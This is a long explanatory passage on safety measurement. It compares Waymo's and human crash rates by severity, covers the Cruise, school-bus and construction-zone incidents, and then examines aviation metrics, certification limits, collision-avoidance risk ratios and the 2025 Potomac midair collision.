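The hub's headline figures are differences from the benchmark, but the crash counts can be calculated from them. Waymo had 55 fewer serious crashes than the benchmark, or 94.8% fewer, so the benchmark is 55/0.948, or 58, which leaves 3 for Waymo. The same calculation for injury crashes (841 fewer, or 82.1%) gives 1,024 for human drivers and 183 for Waymo.

These counts give the severity mix, meaning the shares of minor, serious and fatal events among all events. About 1.6% of Waymo's injury crashes were serious or fatal, compared with 5.7% for human drivers. The fall in serious crashes is then a product of two factors, much as a mean run cost is a frequency times a severity:

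$$\frac{3}{58} \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{183}{1024}}_{0.18} \times \underbrace{\frac{3/183}{58/1024}}_{0.29} \;\approx\; 0.05.$$

Waymo's cars had injury crashes at less than a fifth of the rate of human drivers, and each of those crashes was less than a third as likely to be serious. The injury-crash rate alone would not have shown that a smaller share of the crashes were serious.

The estimate is uncertain because it is based on only three serious crashes. A 95% interval for the underlying count runs from 0.6 to 8.8, so the reduction in serious crashes could be anywhere from 85% to 99%, which is large even at the low end.

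The severity mix is less certain. The interval for the share of Waymo's injury crashes that were serious runs from 0.3% to 4.7%, and its upper end is close to the human share of 5.7%. If Waymo's crashes had the human severity mix, about ten of the 183 would have been serious, and the chance of three or fewer would be below 1%. Waymo's injury crashes are therefore very probably milder than human ones, but how much milder is very uncertain.

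The two benchmarks also differ in that only the 1,024 includes Waymo's correction for unreported crashes. Without the correction, the human figure would be 58 out of 696, or 8.3%. If drivers also leave some serious crashes unreported, but a smaller share than of minor ones, the true human figure lies between 5.7% and 8.3%. The mismatch therefore understates how much milder Waymo's crashes are.

The data may also favor Waymo because recent serious crashes could be missing from the count. Waymo counts a crash as serious only after obtaining a police report that classifies it as serious, and marks it as "unknown" until then. Including two missing crashes would raise the serious share from 1.6% to 2.7%.

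The mix may be milder because more of the remaining crashes are front-to-rear, and being hit from behind is usually less dangerous than being hit from the side. Collisions between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, from 404 expected to 15. Front-to-rear collisions fell by only 48%, from 169 expected to 88, and now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) lists empty cars among the reasons that Waymo's injury rates may look too low, since a robotaxi on its way to collect a passenger has nobody inside to hurt. Waymo answers that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that airbag crashes fell about as much as injury crashes. This is a good answer about the number of injury crashes but a weaker one about the mix of severities, because a violent crash in an empty car cannot seriously injure a passenger.

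### The insurers' study and San Francisco

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, made its own comparison in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), using federal crash reports from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers removed duplicates, crashes off public roads and crashes with the automation switched off. They then read the remaining 736 reports and judged whether an ordinary person would have reported each crash to the police. They counted a crash as reportable if an airbag deployed, but not just because someone complained of pain and then left the scene.

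Only 22% of the crashes passed this test. Waymo had 89 of them, including 64 in driverless operation over about 50 million miles. According to Smart Cities Dive, that is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06. With 64 crashes, the uncertainty from chance alone puts the reduction between about 60% and 76%. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. IIHS could not calculate a rate for Cruise or Zoox, the next largest operators in the data, because neither had supplied its driverless mileage.

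The overall injury result is almost the same as Waymo's 82%, although IIHS lowered the Waymo count to match human reporting habits, whereas Waymo raised the human count. The agreement is reassuring, but both analyses depend on Waymo's own crash reports and mileage. The two sources' results for individual cities look very different.

| City | Waymo's hub: any injury, through June 2026 | IIHS: police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 |
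|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | −71% | −76% |
| San Francisco | −90% | −35% |
| Los Angeles | −65% | −71% |
| Austin | −84% | +4% |

Waymo drove few miles in Austin during the IIHS study period, so the Austin figure means little. San Francisco is harder to explain because it is Waymo's best city in the hub data but a weak one in the IIHS study.

The gap may be partly due to the IIHS count including crashes with only property damage, which Waymo notes are systematically missing from California police records. Those omissions would make human drivers look safer than they are and shrink Waymo's apparent advantage. But IIHS found a 71% reduction in Los Angeles, which is also in California, so missing police reports can explain the gap only if underreporting is much worse in San Francisco.

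The human benchmark affects these reductions more than is apparent from the table. Waymo's injury rate ranges only from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. San Francisco ranks first in the hub because its benchmark is so high, even though Waymo's injury rate is higher there than in Phoenix. Without the correction for unreported injuries, San Francisco's reduction would still be 85%.

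The periods differ too. More than four fifths of the hub's miles came after the IIHS study ended, and Waymo has changed its software many times since. An IIHS injury rate for San Francisco alone would show whether the gap comes from the choice of outcome or from something else. Until then, a reader who sees only "90% safer in San Francisco" or only "35% safer in San Francisco" will be misled, because the two figures measure different things.

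### Disengagements and Tesla's figures

Before driverless fleets had many crashes to count, people usually measured their safety by the disengagement rate, which is how often, per mile of testing, a safety driver takes over or the software hands back control. For years California required companies to report their disengagements, and journalists ranked the companies by them. A company could improve its rate by testing on easy streets or by telling its drivers to wait longer before intervening, which might make the tests more dangerous. The rate also counted a takeover to avoid a pothole the same as one to avoid a child. The federal order does not ask for disengagements. In its 2026 review, NHTSA also decided against requiring near-miss reports because of the extra work for companies.

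Tesla's long-running figures had different faults. The company published the miles its cars drove per crash with driver assistance on, next to a national average. A human was supervising those cars, so the figure measured the driver and the software together. Drivers also tend to use such systems on highways, where crashes are rarer per mile. Tesla counted mainly crashes severe enough to set off an airbag or similar restraint, while the national average included milder ones.

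Miles per crash is an awkward unit because the same gain in miles can mean different reductions in crash rate. In an example that Waymo quotes, one system drives 1 million miles per crash against a benchmark of 750,000, and another drives 500,000 against 250,000. Both beat their benchmark by 250,000 miles, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile than its benchmark and the second has 50% fewer.

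For driver-assistance systems like Tesla's, the federal order requires reports only of crashes that involve a death, a hospital visit, an airbag deployment or a vulnerable road user. Better monitoring can make a manufacturer's cars look less safe in these reports. NHTSA cautions that a manufacturer whose cars transmit crash data automatically may report more crashes than one that relies on customer complaints.

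Tesla's cars without a human supervisor had driven only about 380,000 miles by July 2026, according to Electrek. At the Austin benchmark rate in Waymo's hub, human drivers would average 1.2 injury crashes over that distance and would have none about 29% of the time, so even a record with no injury crashes would prove very little about the cars' safety.

### The Cruise crash

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, is the best-known case of a good crash rate followed by a severe crash. In April 2023 it reported that, over its first million driverless miles, its cars had been in 54% fewer collisions than human drivers in a comparable setting, and 73% fewer collisions with a meaningful risk of injury.

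On October 2 of that year, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but still hit her. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, saying among other things that the company had withheld information about the dragging. Cruise then recalled the software in all 950 of its cars.

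The earlier figures had little to do with crashes of this kind, so the crash did not prove them wrong. At the hub's San Francisco benchmark of 0.39 serious crashes per million miles, human drivers would go a million miles without a serious crash about two thirds of the time. So a million miles is almost useless for comparing serious crashes, though it is enough to compare minor collisions.

Severity tiers would have counted this crash as one serious injury, which is better than counting it as one collision. But they would not have shown why it alarmed engineers so much. After another driver caused the first impact, the Cruise car decided to move with a person underneath it, and every car with the same software might have done the same.

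### School buses and construction zones

Waymo's two most prominent recent failures barely appear in crash data. The first involved school buses, which US drivers must stop for when they are loading or unloading children with red lights flashing. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a Waymo software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025 changed how the cars predicted other vehicles' behavior. Some cars stopped for a school bus, then drove past its extended stop arm because the software wrongly determined that they were blocking the bus. Police had issued 12 citations by mid-November, but there were no collisions. Waymo fixed the software that month and recalled 3,067 vehicles in December.

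The violations continued after the fix. The software was only partly to blame in one case, which *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes. The report is from the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly and sent a query to a remote human assistant about whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the recall had worked, since most of the incidents had come after the fix.

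Waymo maintains that its cars behave better around school buses than people do. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* quotes its chief safety officer, who also praised the Austin school district for reportedly reducing violations by human drivers from more than 10,000 a year, but gave no current figure. By then Waymo had at least two dozen violations there. Waymo may well be right, since five human drivers passed the same bus on January 12. But a fair comparison would need violations per encounter with a stopped bus for both kinds of driver, and the published counts don't include the number of encounters.

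None of these two dozen illegal passes appears in any row of the hub, because nobody was hurt. But a Waymo car that hit a student near a school in Santa Monica would add one to the any-injury row, even though a careful driver might also have hit the student. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports preliminary findings that the student stepped out between queued cars and had minor injuries.

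A fault in a single software release would be hard to see in the hub's figures, even if it injured people. Waymo reasonably pools all its releases, because splitting them would leave too few crashes for firm conclusions. If a faulty release had caused five extra injury crashes, Waymo's total would have risen from 183 to 188, and its advantage over human drivers would have fallen from 82.1% to 81.6%.

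The second failure happened on freeways, which the hub leaves out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six times in April 2026 when Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo suspended freeway driving and recalled 3,871 vehicles. The American Bazaar (2026) counts this as the company's sixth recall, after others for flooded roads, gates and telephone poles.

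The intervals around Waymo's crash counts rely on crashes being independent. That is roughly true of human drivers, but cars that share software can fail together, as with seven cars making the same mistake on one day. The interval of 0.6 to 8.8 serious crashes is therefore probably too narrow as a guide to the future, especially after a major software update.

### When the remaining harm falls on one group

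In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, the safety engineer Koopman argues that a lower rate of harm is necessary but not enough. He imagines that every car in the US becomes driverless overnight and road deaths fall from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child in a school-zone crosswalk, killed by a speeding car that ran a red light. Koopman expects the public to be outraged despite the lower total, with good reason.

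Koopman calls such patterns risk hot spots. They include harm concentrated on a vulnerable group, harm that results from breaking traffic law, and harm caused by one identifiable design fault. Passing stopped school buses fits all three, even before anyone is hurt. He wants a separate requirement that no group of road users face substantially more risk than before, even if everyone else is safer.

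Defenders of the rates reply that deaths and serious injuries matter most, and that rates broken down by severity measure them directly. eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* reports an argument that neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin based on an earlier version of Waymo's data. He noted that more than 39,000 Americans died in vehicle crashes in a year, and that doctors end a medical trial early when a treatment works so well that withholding it would be wrong. The head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, quoted by Smart Cities Dive, says that people should judge the technology on millions of miles of data rather than "a single viral video".

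The hub has some direct evidence on Koopman's worry. Waymo had 7 injury crashes involving pedestrians against 93 expected, 9 involving cyclists against 65, and 8 involving motorcyclists against 43. These groups account for 13% of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with 20% for human drivers. So far, Waymo's lower total has not come at the expense of people outside cars. But seven pedestrian crashes are too few to break down further, and the hub has no figures for children or school zones. A concentration of risk that small would show up in traffic violations long before it showed up in injury rates.

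Slotkin's comparison with medicine supports both sides. Doctors who end a trial early because the treatment works still report its side effects and avoid giving it to patients it harms.

Koopman's thought experiment is also less decisive than it seems, because operators usually have other options. If the only choice were between 40,000 deaths a year and his 10,000, rejecting driverless cars would mean 30,000 more deaths a year, and public outrage would not make that the better choice. But Waymo stopped using freeways while it worked on handling construction zones, and kept driving elsewhere. When the Austin school district asked it to stop operating during the hours when school buses run, Waymo refused, according to CBS News. Agreeing would have removed the risk in exchange for a few hours of service a day in one city. The large reduction in serious crashes is a good reason to keep the cars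 on the road, but it does little to justify refusing that request.

The two sides also disagree about the denominator. Koopman prefers deaths per person to deaths per mile, because cheap robotaxis could lead people to travel more. Waymo replies that total driving would have to grow by more than 80% before crashes increased. This understates Waymo's case, because with an injury rate 82% lower, it could drive about 5.6 miles for every human-driven mile it replaced before injury crashes rose. This calculation doesn't apply to passengers who would otherwise have taken a bus or train, since their trips replace no car miles.

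NHTSA now plans to test specific behavior as well as collect crash reports. Stillman reports in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* that the agency wants to define "behavioral competencies" for driverless cars, with objective tests, before the end of President Trump's term. According to a federal rulemaking notice published by the Office of Management and Budget, NHTSA will also look for metrics that predict safety outcomes. Crash rates can't catch a faulty software release before it reaches the road, but a test of stopping for school buses could.

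## How does aviation combine accident rates, severity classes and limits on catastrophe?

Aviation regulators use different safety measures before and after an aircraft starts carrying passengers. Beforehand, designers must keep the probability of each possible failure below a limit that depends on how much harm the failure would do. Afterward, annual reports give rates of fatal accidents and deaths, and air traffic agencies sort close calls by severity. Even so, nobody acted on years of recorded close calls near Washington's Reagan National Airport before a collision there killed 67 people in January 2025.

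### Fewer fatal accidents, more deaths

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is the UN agency for air transport. Its latest figures, from July 2026, cover scheduled commercial flights by airplanes weighing more than 5,700 kilograms.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 95 | 85 |
| Accidents per million departures | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Fatal accidents | 10 | 4 |
| Fatal accidents per million departures | 0.27 | 0.11 |
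| Deaths | 296 | 387 |
| Deaths per billion passengers | 65 | 78 |

Flying became safer in 2025 by the first four measures and more dangerous by the other two. As with Waymo's serious crashes, the change in deaths splits into a frequency factor and a severity factor:

$$\frac{387}{296} \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{4}{10}}_{0.4} \times \underbrace{\frac{387/4}{296/10}}_{3.3} \;\approx\; 1.3.$$

Fatal accidents fell by 60%, but each killed more than three times as many people on average. Nearly all of that increase came from one crash on June 12, 2025, when an Air India Boeing 787 went down just after takeoff from Ahmedabad, killing 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground (Flight Safety Foundation). Without it, the year's deaths would have fallen to 127. The crash killed more people than the average of about 175 a year who died in airliner accidents from 2020 to 2024, according to the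 Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026).

The drop from ten fatal accidents to four is weaker evidence of progress than it looks. If the true rate had been the same in both years, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 18% of the time.

IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, recorded eight fatal accidents in the same year, up from seven, while ICAO recorded a fall from ten to four. IATA includes charters and other unscheduled flights, which probably explains some of the difference. It still counted fewer accidents overall than ICAO, at 51, because it ignores damage below a threshold of at most $1 million. IATA has not raised that threshold for inflation since 2005, so milder damage now counts as an accident and hides some of the real improvement. In 2025 it also stopped publishing a rate of "hull losses", or destroyed aircraft, after noticing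 that owners wrote off some airplanes because they were uneconomic to repair rather than severely damaged.

IATA publishes another measure, fatality risk, that is much less sensitive to the size of the aircraft. For $N$ flights, with $f_j$ the share of people on board who died in accident $j$,

$$\text{fatality risk} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j f_j.$$

The Air India crash adds 241/242 to the sum, and a cargo flight on which both pilots die adds slightly more. Fatality risk estimates a person's chance of dying on a randomly chosen flight, which doesn't depend on how many other people are on board. It rose from 0.06 per million flights in 2024 to 0.17 in 2025. Multiplying by the number of flights gives the equivalent of 2.3 accidents without survivors in 2024 and 6.6 in 2025. The risk nearly tripled with only one more fatal accident because far fewer people survived the fatal accidents of 2025.

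All of these measures vary widely from year to year. IATA's *Safety Report* (2026) lists one fatal accident in 2023, seven in 2024 and eight in 2025. Five-year averages are steadier, at one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights in 2021–2025, compared with one per 3.5 million in 2012–2016. Averaging does less to steady the number of deaths, because a single accident can account for a large share of them. The Air India crash caused about a quarter of all onboard deaths in IATA's latest five-year period.

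ICAO sets its priorities by deaths as well as by frequency. The most common accidents in IATA's data for 2025 were tail strikes, landing-gear failures, runway excursions and damage on the ground. Of these, ICAO treats only runway excursions as high-risk. Its five high-risk types also include midair collisions and flying a working airplane into terrain. Only one airplane flew into terrain in 2025, but that accident caused more than 10% of the year's deaths.

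### The US target

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, measures airline safety in deaths per 100 million people on board. According to its *FY 2021 Portfolio of Goals*, the agency counts everyone who dies as a result of an accident, including people on the ground, and divides by the number of passengers and crew on US airlines. It aimed to halve the rate from a 1997–2006 baseline of 8.9 to 4.4 by 2025.

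The rate has been far below the target. It never exceeded 0.6 from fiscal 2015 to 2021, and the U.S. Department of Transportation's *FY 2026 Performance Plan* (2025) gives 0.0 for fiscal 2024. The plan prints the unit as deaths per million people, which would make the target a hundred times looser. In January 2025, four months after fiscal 2024 ended, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided over Washington.

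Roughly a billion people a year board US airlines, so 67 deaths correspond to a rate of about 6.7 per 100 million boardings, well above the target. There is no official rate to check this against. The U.S. Department of Transportation had no performance results for that year because the new administration was redefining its goals, according to the department's *Fiscal Year 2025 Agency Financial Report* (2026). The national accident tables in the National Transportation Safety Board's *Statistical Reviews* (2026) still ended with 2024 after their April 2026 update.

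A limit of 4.4 allows about 44 deaths a year. The country will meet it in almost any year without a major crash and miss it in a year when one well-filled airliner crashes. The FAA acknowledges that a single accident can change the rate a lot. The rate can show passengers how small their risk has been over a decade, but the agency cannot use it to judge whether this year's operations are more dangerous than last year's.

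For private flying, where fatal accidents are much more common, the FAA measures fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours. The rate was 0.68 in fiscal 2024. Because the rate is based on many accidents, no single crash can dominate it.

### Severity classes on the runway

Because airline crashes are rare, air traffic agencies also count events that could have led to one. One such event is a runway incursion, the incorrect presence of an aircraft, vehicle or person on the protected area of a runway. The FAA sorts incursions into four classes.

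| Class | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | The aircraft or vehicles narrowly avoided a collision |
| B | There was a significant chance of a collision, and someone may have had to react quickly |
| C | There was ample time or distance to avoid a collision |
| D | The incursion had no immediate safety consequence |

Kolomiiets (2026), in *Airport-level runway-incursion rates normalized by movements*, cites a federal audit that found 1,758 incursions in fiscal 2024, of which nine, or one in 195, were in class A or B. Almost all the incursions in a headline count are therefore class C or D events, such as a pilot rolling past a stop line while the nearest landing aircraft is still miles away.

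When Kolomiiets extracted data from the FAA's own database, it listed slightly fewer incursions for fiscal 2024 (1,679), and 1,477 for fiscal 2025. The severe classes could easily have risen despite this 12% drop in the total, because they make up only about half a percent of all incursions.

One of the FAA's performance measures is the number of severe (class A and B) incursions per million takeoffs and landings (National Academies, *Performance Measures for State Aviation Agencies*, 2020). Kolomiiets' data imply about 54 million takeoffs and landings a year at airports with control towers, so nine severe incursions in a year is a rate of about 0.17 per million. He calculates a rate of 29.4 per million for all classes together over fiscal years 2008 to 2024.

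The rate of severe events is closer to what matters but much noisier. With nine events in a year, a 95% interval for the underlying yearly number runs from about four to 17. If the count fell to five the next year, the FAA would have little reason to think safety had improved.

Missing classifications could also distort it. In Kolomiiets' data, 13.1% of incursions, or around 200 in an average year, have no severity class. If 2% of those were severe, the yearly count of A and B events would rise by four.

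The classes also depend partly on luck. If a pilot crosses a runway without permission, the event is a D when the runway is empty but an A when an airliner is taking off, even though the pilot made the same mistake. Some researchers whom Kolomiiets cites want to grade incursions by a modeled chance of collision instead of by how close the aircraft came. Both mistakes would then get the same grade, but that grade would depend on the model. Separately, the FAA has used an index that weights surface events by severity and combines them into one score.

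### High-risk losses of separation

In the air, controllers usually keep aircraft under radar control at least three nautical miles apart near an airport, or 1,000 feet apart vertically. When two aircraft come closer than the applicable standard, they have lost separation. The National Academies' report describes an FAA measure for these events called the system risk event rate:

$$\text{system risk event rate} = 1000 \times \frac{\text{high-risk losses of separation}}{\text{all losses of separation}},$$

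which the agency calculates over a rolling 12 months.

The denominator here is losses of separation, not flights. The rate therefore measures the mix of severities, like the share of Waymo's injury crashes that were serious, but not how often separation fails. Suppose a region has 20 high-risk losses among 1,000 in one year, then 30 among 2,000 the next. The rate improves from 20 to 15 per thousand, although high-risk losses have risen by half. Better detection could also lower the rate, because automatic tracking mostly adds minor events that nobody used to report.

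A regulator can avoid this problem by publishing high-risk losses of separation per million flights next to the ratio. The ratio still helps to spot a change in the kind of error, for instance if controllers lose separation no more often than before but notice it later.

### A limit for each class of failure

Designers of airliners must assess safety before accident rates are available. US and European rules require them to list the ways an aircraft's systems could fail, such as a loss of all pitch control, and to assign each "failure condition" to a severity class. The permitted probability falls as the severity rises.

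| Class | Typical effect | Guideline limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

Regulators derived the last figure from experience. Airliners once had a serious accident about once per million flight hours, and failures of onboard systems caused about a tenth of those. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, and they assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions. Dividing the allowance equally gives

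$$10^{-6} \times \frac{1}{10} \times \frac{1}{100} = 10^{-9}.$$

The limit applies to each failure condition separately, so a good result in one class cannot offset a bad one in another. Suppose a minor failure costs $30,000, a catastrophic one costs $2 billion, and an airline can choose between two designs.

| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Minor failures per flight hour | 1 in 10,000 | 9 in 10,000 |
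| Catastrophic failures per flight hour | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 billion |
| Average cost per flight hour | $23 | $29 |
| Meets both limits? | no | yes |

Design A has fewer failures and a lower average cost than Design B, but it exceeds the limit for catastrophic failures by a factor of ten and would fail certification. Design B would pass despite its many small faults. An evaluator who used the average cost would choose A.

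Engineers average the probability of each failure over all the flights that an aircraft type is likely to make, so the probability on a particular flight, such as one through heavy ice, may exceed the limit.

Limits of this kind do not cap the total risk either. An aircraft with 1,000 catastrophic failure conditions, each at its limit, would lose control or break up about once per million hours, ten times as often as the regulators intended. In practice, airliners do much better. If the average flight lasts two hours, the world's scheduled fleet flies about 76 million hours a year. At the intended rate of one catastrophic system failure per 10 million hours, it would have seven or eight such crashes a year, but ICAO counted four fatal accidents from all causes in 2025.

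Nobody can verify one in a billion by test flying. By the rule of three, it would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 40 years of flying by the whole world fleet. Engineers calculate the probability from the failure rates of parts instead. If a flight computer fails once in 100,000 hours and an aircraft carries two, the chance that both fail in the same hour is

$$10^{-5} \times 10^{-5} = 10^{-10},$$

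which is safely below the limit. But this holds only if the computers fail independently. If one failure in a hundred has a cause that disables both, such as a shared power supply, the chance is at least $10^{-5} \times 0.01 = 10^{-7}$, a hundred times the limit. The rules therefore also forbid any single failure from being catastrophic, however unlikely it seems.

Two computers running the same software will make the same software error. Regulators do not accept a failure probability for software. They require a more rigorous development process when an error would have worse consequences.

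This approach depends on putting each failure in the right severity class. Boeing rated an unintended activation of the 737 MAX's MCAS software, which pushes the nose down, as "major" in normal flight, assuming that pilots would recognize and counteract it within seconds. The software took its input from one sensor at a time, which would have been much harder to justify if the failure had been classed as catastrophic. No probability calculation within the "major" class would have prevented the two crashes in 2018 and 2019, in which the crews could not recover and 346 people died.

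### Collisions prevented and collisions caused

An airborne collision avoidance system tracks nearby aircraft and, if one gets too close, instructs the pilots to climb or descend. Most airliners carry one called TCAS, which a newer family called ACAS X is replacing. Midair collisions are so rare that these systems are hard to judge by accident rates, so engineers test them in simulation.

They generate a large number of encounters between two aircraft and run each one twice, with the system and without it. In practice they count near midair collisions, in which the aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, but "collision" will do here. Let $N_0$ be the number of collisions without the system. With the system, $U$ of these still happen because it failed to prevent them, and $I$ new ones happen because its instructions sent aircraft into each other. The risk ratio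 is

$$R = \frac{U + I}{N_0}.$$

A ratio of 0.1 means the system removes 90% of the risk, and a ratio above 1 means it adds more risk than it removes. Engineers call $U/N_0$ the unresolved part and $I/N_0$ the induced part.

Suppose they test two systems on a million encounters, of which 1,000 would end in a collision without any system.

| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions it failed to prevent | 95 | 10 |
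| Collisions it caused | 5 | 70 |
| Overall risk ratio | 0.10 | 0.08 |

System Y has a better ratio and fewer total collisions, but it causes 14 times as many collisions between aircraft that would otherwise have passed each other safely. Someone who saw only the two ratios would choose Y without learning this.

One could reply that a death is a death, and that Y saves 20 more aircraft pairs from colliding. That is a fair argument for Y in these million encounters, but it may not hold elsewhere. Collisions that a system fails to prevent can occur only in dangerous encounters, while the ones it causes come from the safe encounters, which are far more common. If $p$ is the share of encounters that would end in a collision without the system, $u$ the chance that the system fails in one of those, and $i$ the chance that it causes a collision in a safe encounter, then

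$$R = u + i\,\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

As the airspace becomes safer, $p$ falls and the second term grows. The table applies the same two systems to quieter airspace.

| Collisions per million encounters without a system | Ratio for X | Ratio for Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 0.71 |
| 50 | 0.20 | 1.41 |

In the quietest airspace, Y would increase the number of collisions by 41%. An engineer can calculate this from the two parts, but not from the single ratio in the original test. The two kinds of failure also need different repairs. A system that fails to prevent collisions may need to warn earlier, while one that causes them may need to warn less often or coordinate better with the other aircraft.

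Real collisions can have this cause. In 2002 a Russian airliner and a cargo jet approached each other at the same altitude over Überlingen, Germany. TCAS instructed the airliner to climb and the cargo jet to descend, but a controller had told the airliner to descend. The airliner's crew followed the controller and the cargo crew followed TCAS, so both planes descended and collided, killing 71 people. If the cargo jet had stayed level, the airliner might well have passed beneath it. The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian while pulling over also did harm through a maneuver its designers meant as a safety measure.

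### The collision over the Potomac

On the evening of January 29, 2025, American Airlines flight 5342, a regional jet with 64 people on board, was about to land at Reagan National. An Army Black Hawk helicopter with a crew of three was flying down the Potomac River on a published helicopter route that passed beneath the jet's approach. The two aircraft collided half a mile from the airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) calls the collision the deadliest US aviation accident since November 2001.

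The helicopter crew had twice told the controller that they could see the jet and would keep clear of it by eye. They probably had the wrong airplane in view, since five were approaching in the dark. Their radio did not pick up the word "circling" in the controller's description of the jet's path, and their own transmission blocked part of a later instruction to pass behind the jet. One controller was handling 12 aircraft, both helicopters and airplanes.

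The route left little room for such mistakes. A helicopter at the route's 200-foot limit over the river's eastern shore would pass only about 75 feet below an airplane on a normal approach to that runway, and the gap would be smaller farther out over the water. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, NTSB chairwoman Jennifer Homendy gave Congress the investigators' analysis, which draws on several sets of records of close calls around the airport.

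| Record | Event | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots' voluntary reports, 2020–2024 | Close call between a helicopter and an airplane | 1.5 |
| Radar tracks, 2018–2025 | Helicopter on either of two routes within 500 feet of an airplane | 5.6 |
| TCAS signals, 2023–2025 | Instruction to climb or descend within 10 nautical miles of the airport | 15 |
| Radar tracks, 2018–2025 | Helicopter on either of the two routes within 1,000 feet of an airplane | 65.6 |
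| FAA risk-detection system, 2021–2024 | Helicopter and airplane within 1 nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically | 390 |

The radar tracks show 4,067 encounters within 1,000 feet and 348 within 500 feet from January 2018 to February 2025. That period has 86 months, but the totals match the monthly averages only if they cover 62, so some months are probably missing from the data.

The FAA had not used the radar tracks to look for close encounters before the accident. Its automatic system for flagging risky events did produce 874 reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision, even though pilots and controllers reported several close calls in the same period. According to Homendy, the reviews were subjective and mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule. Reviewers did not normally look up the voluntary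 reports about the same events.

A check for broken rules was likely to miss this danger. Once a pilot agrees to keep clear by eye, the usual minimum distances no longer apply, so a helicopter can legally pass very close to an airliner. Such a pass might not count as a loss of separation, in which case it would be left out of both the numerator and the denominator of the system risk event rate. The airline fatality rate did not show the danger either, since it was 0.0 for the previous fiscal year.

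Others could have acted on the records but did not have them. The Army did not take part in the FAA's data-sharing program. The airline saw its own TCAS events, often months late, but not the radar data. Helicopter crews mostly didn't know they had set off alarms in airliners, and one operator changed its procedures as soon as it found out.

A working group of tower controllers had recognized the danger without a database. After a near collision in the same place in 2013, the group proposed moving or removing that section of the route, but the FAA did neither. The FAA also refused to mark collision "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, on the grounds that the term applies to airport surfaces.

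By themselves, the 348 passes within 500 feet do not show whether Washington was unusually dangerous, because the NTSB had no comparable counts for other busy airports. It acknowledges that without a standard definition of "too close", nobody can compare locations or track one over time. But the FAA didn't need a comparison to see that a gap of 75 feet was too small, and the radar data could have shown it how often aircraft were using that gap.

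The control tower's alarm for possible conflicts had a related fault. It sounds and looks the same whether aircraft are about to collide or are already moving apart. It was audible in the background of 18 of the controller's transmissions during the half hour before the accident. Homendy cites 2007 research estimating that 81% to 87% of such alerts are nuisances. The controller took about six seconds to respond to the alarm for the helicopter and the jet, partly because he was finishing a call to another aircraft.

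The jet's TCAS worked as designed but gave no instruction to climb, because the system withholds such instructions close to the ground. Allowing them at lower altitudes would prevent more collisions but could also cause accidents by sending a landing airplane into other traffic, so the choice of cutoff trades one part of the risk ratio against the other. The NTSB therefore asked the FAA to study a lower cutoff instead of demanding one.

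In simulations of the accident, a version of ACAS X for helicopters reduced the risk of a near collision by more than half (a risk ratio below 0.5). The NTSB wants the FAA to require it on helicopters in the busiest airspace once the technical standard is ready. Regulators will need a much broader set of simulations to estimate how often the system would cause problems in harmless encounters, because simulations of one collision provide little evidence about that.

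The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* gives the probable cause as a combination of the FAA's placement of the route, its failure to review routes and data or act on warnings, and the air traffic system's reliance on pilots to see and avoid each other. It also faults the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear and the Army's failure to make pilots aware of altimeter errors. The board made 50 new recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA. Several concern measurement:

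- an objective definition of a close encounter, with a public database of where they happen
- prompt notice to everyone involved in a near collision or a TCAS instruction
- controller alarms that distinguish severe conflicts from mild ones
- an audit of how the FAA's air traffic arm manages and shares safety data

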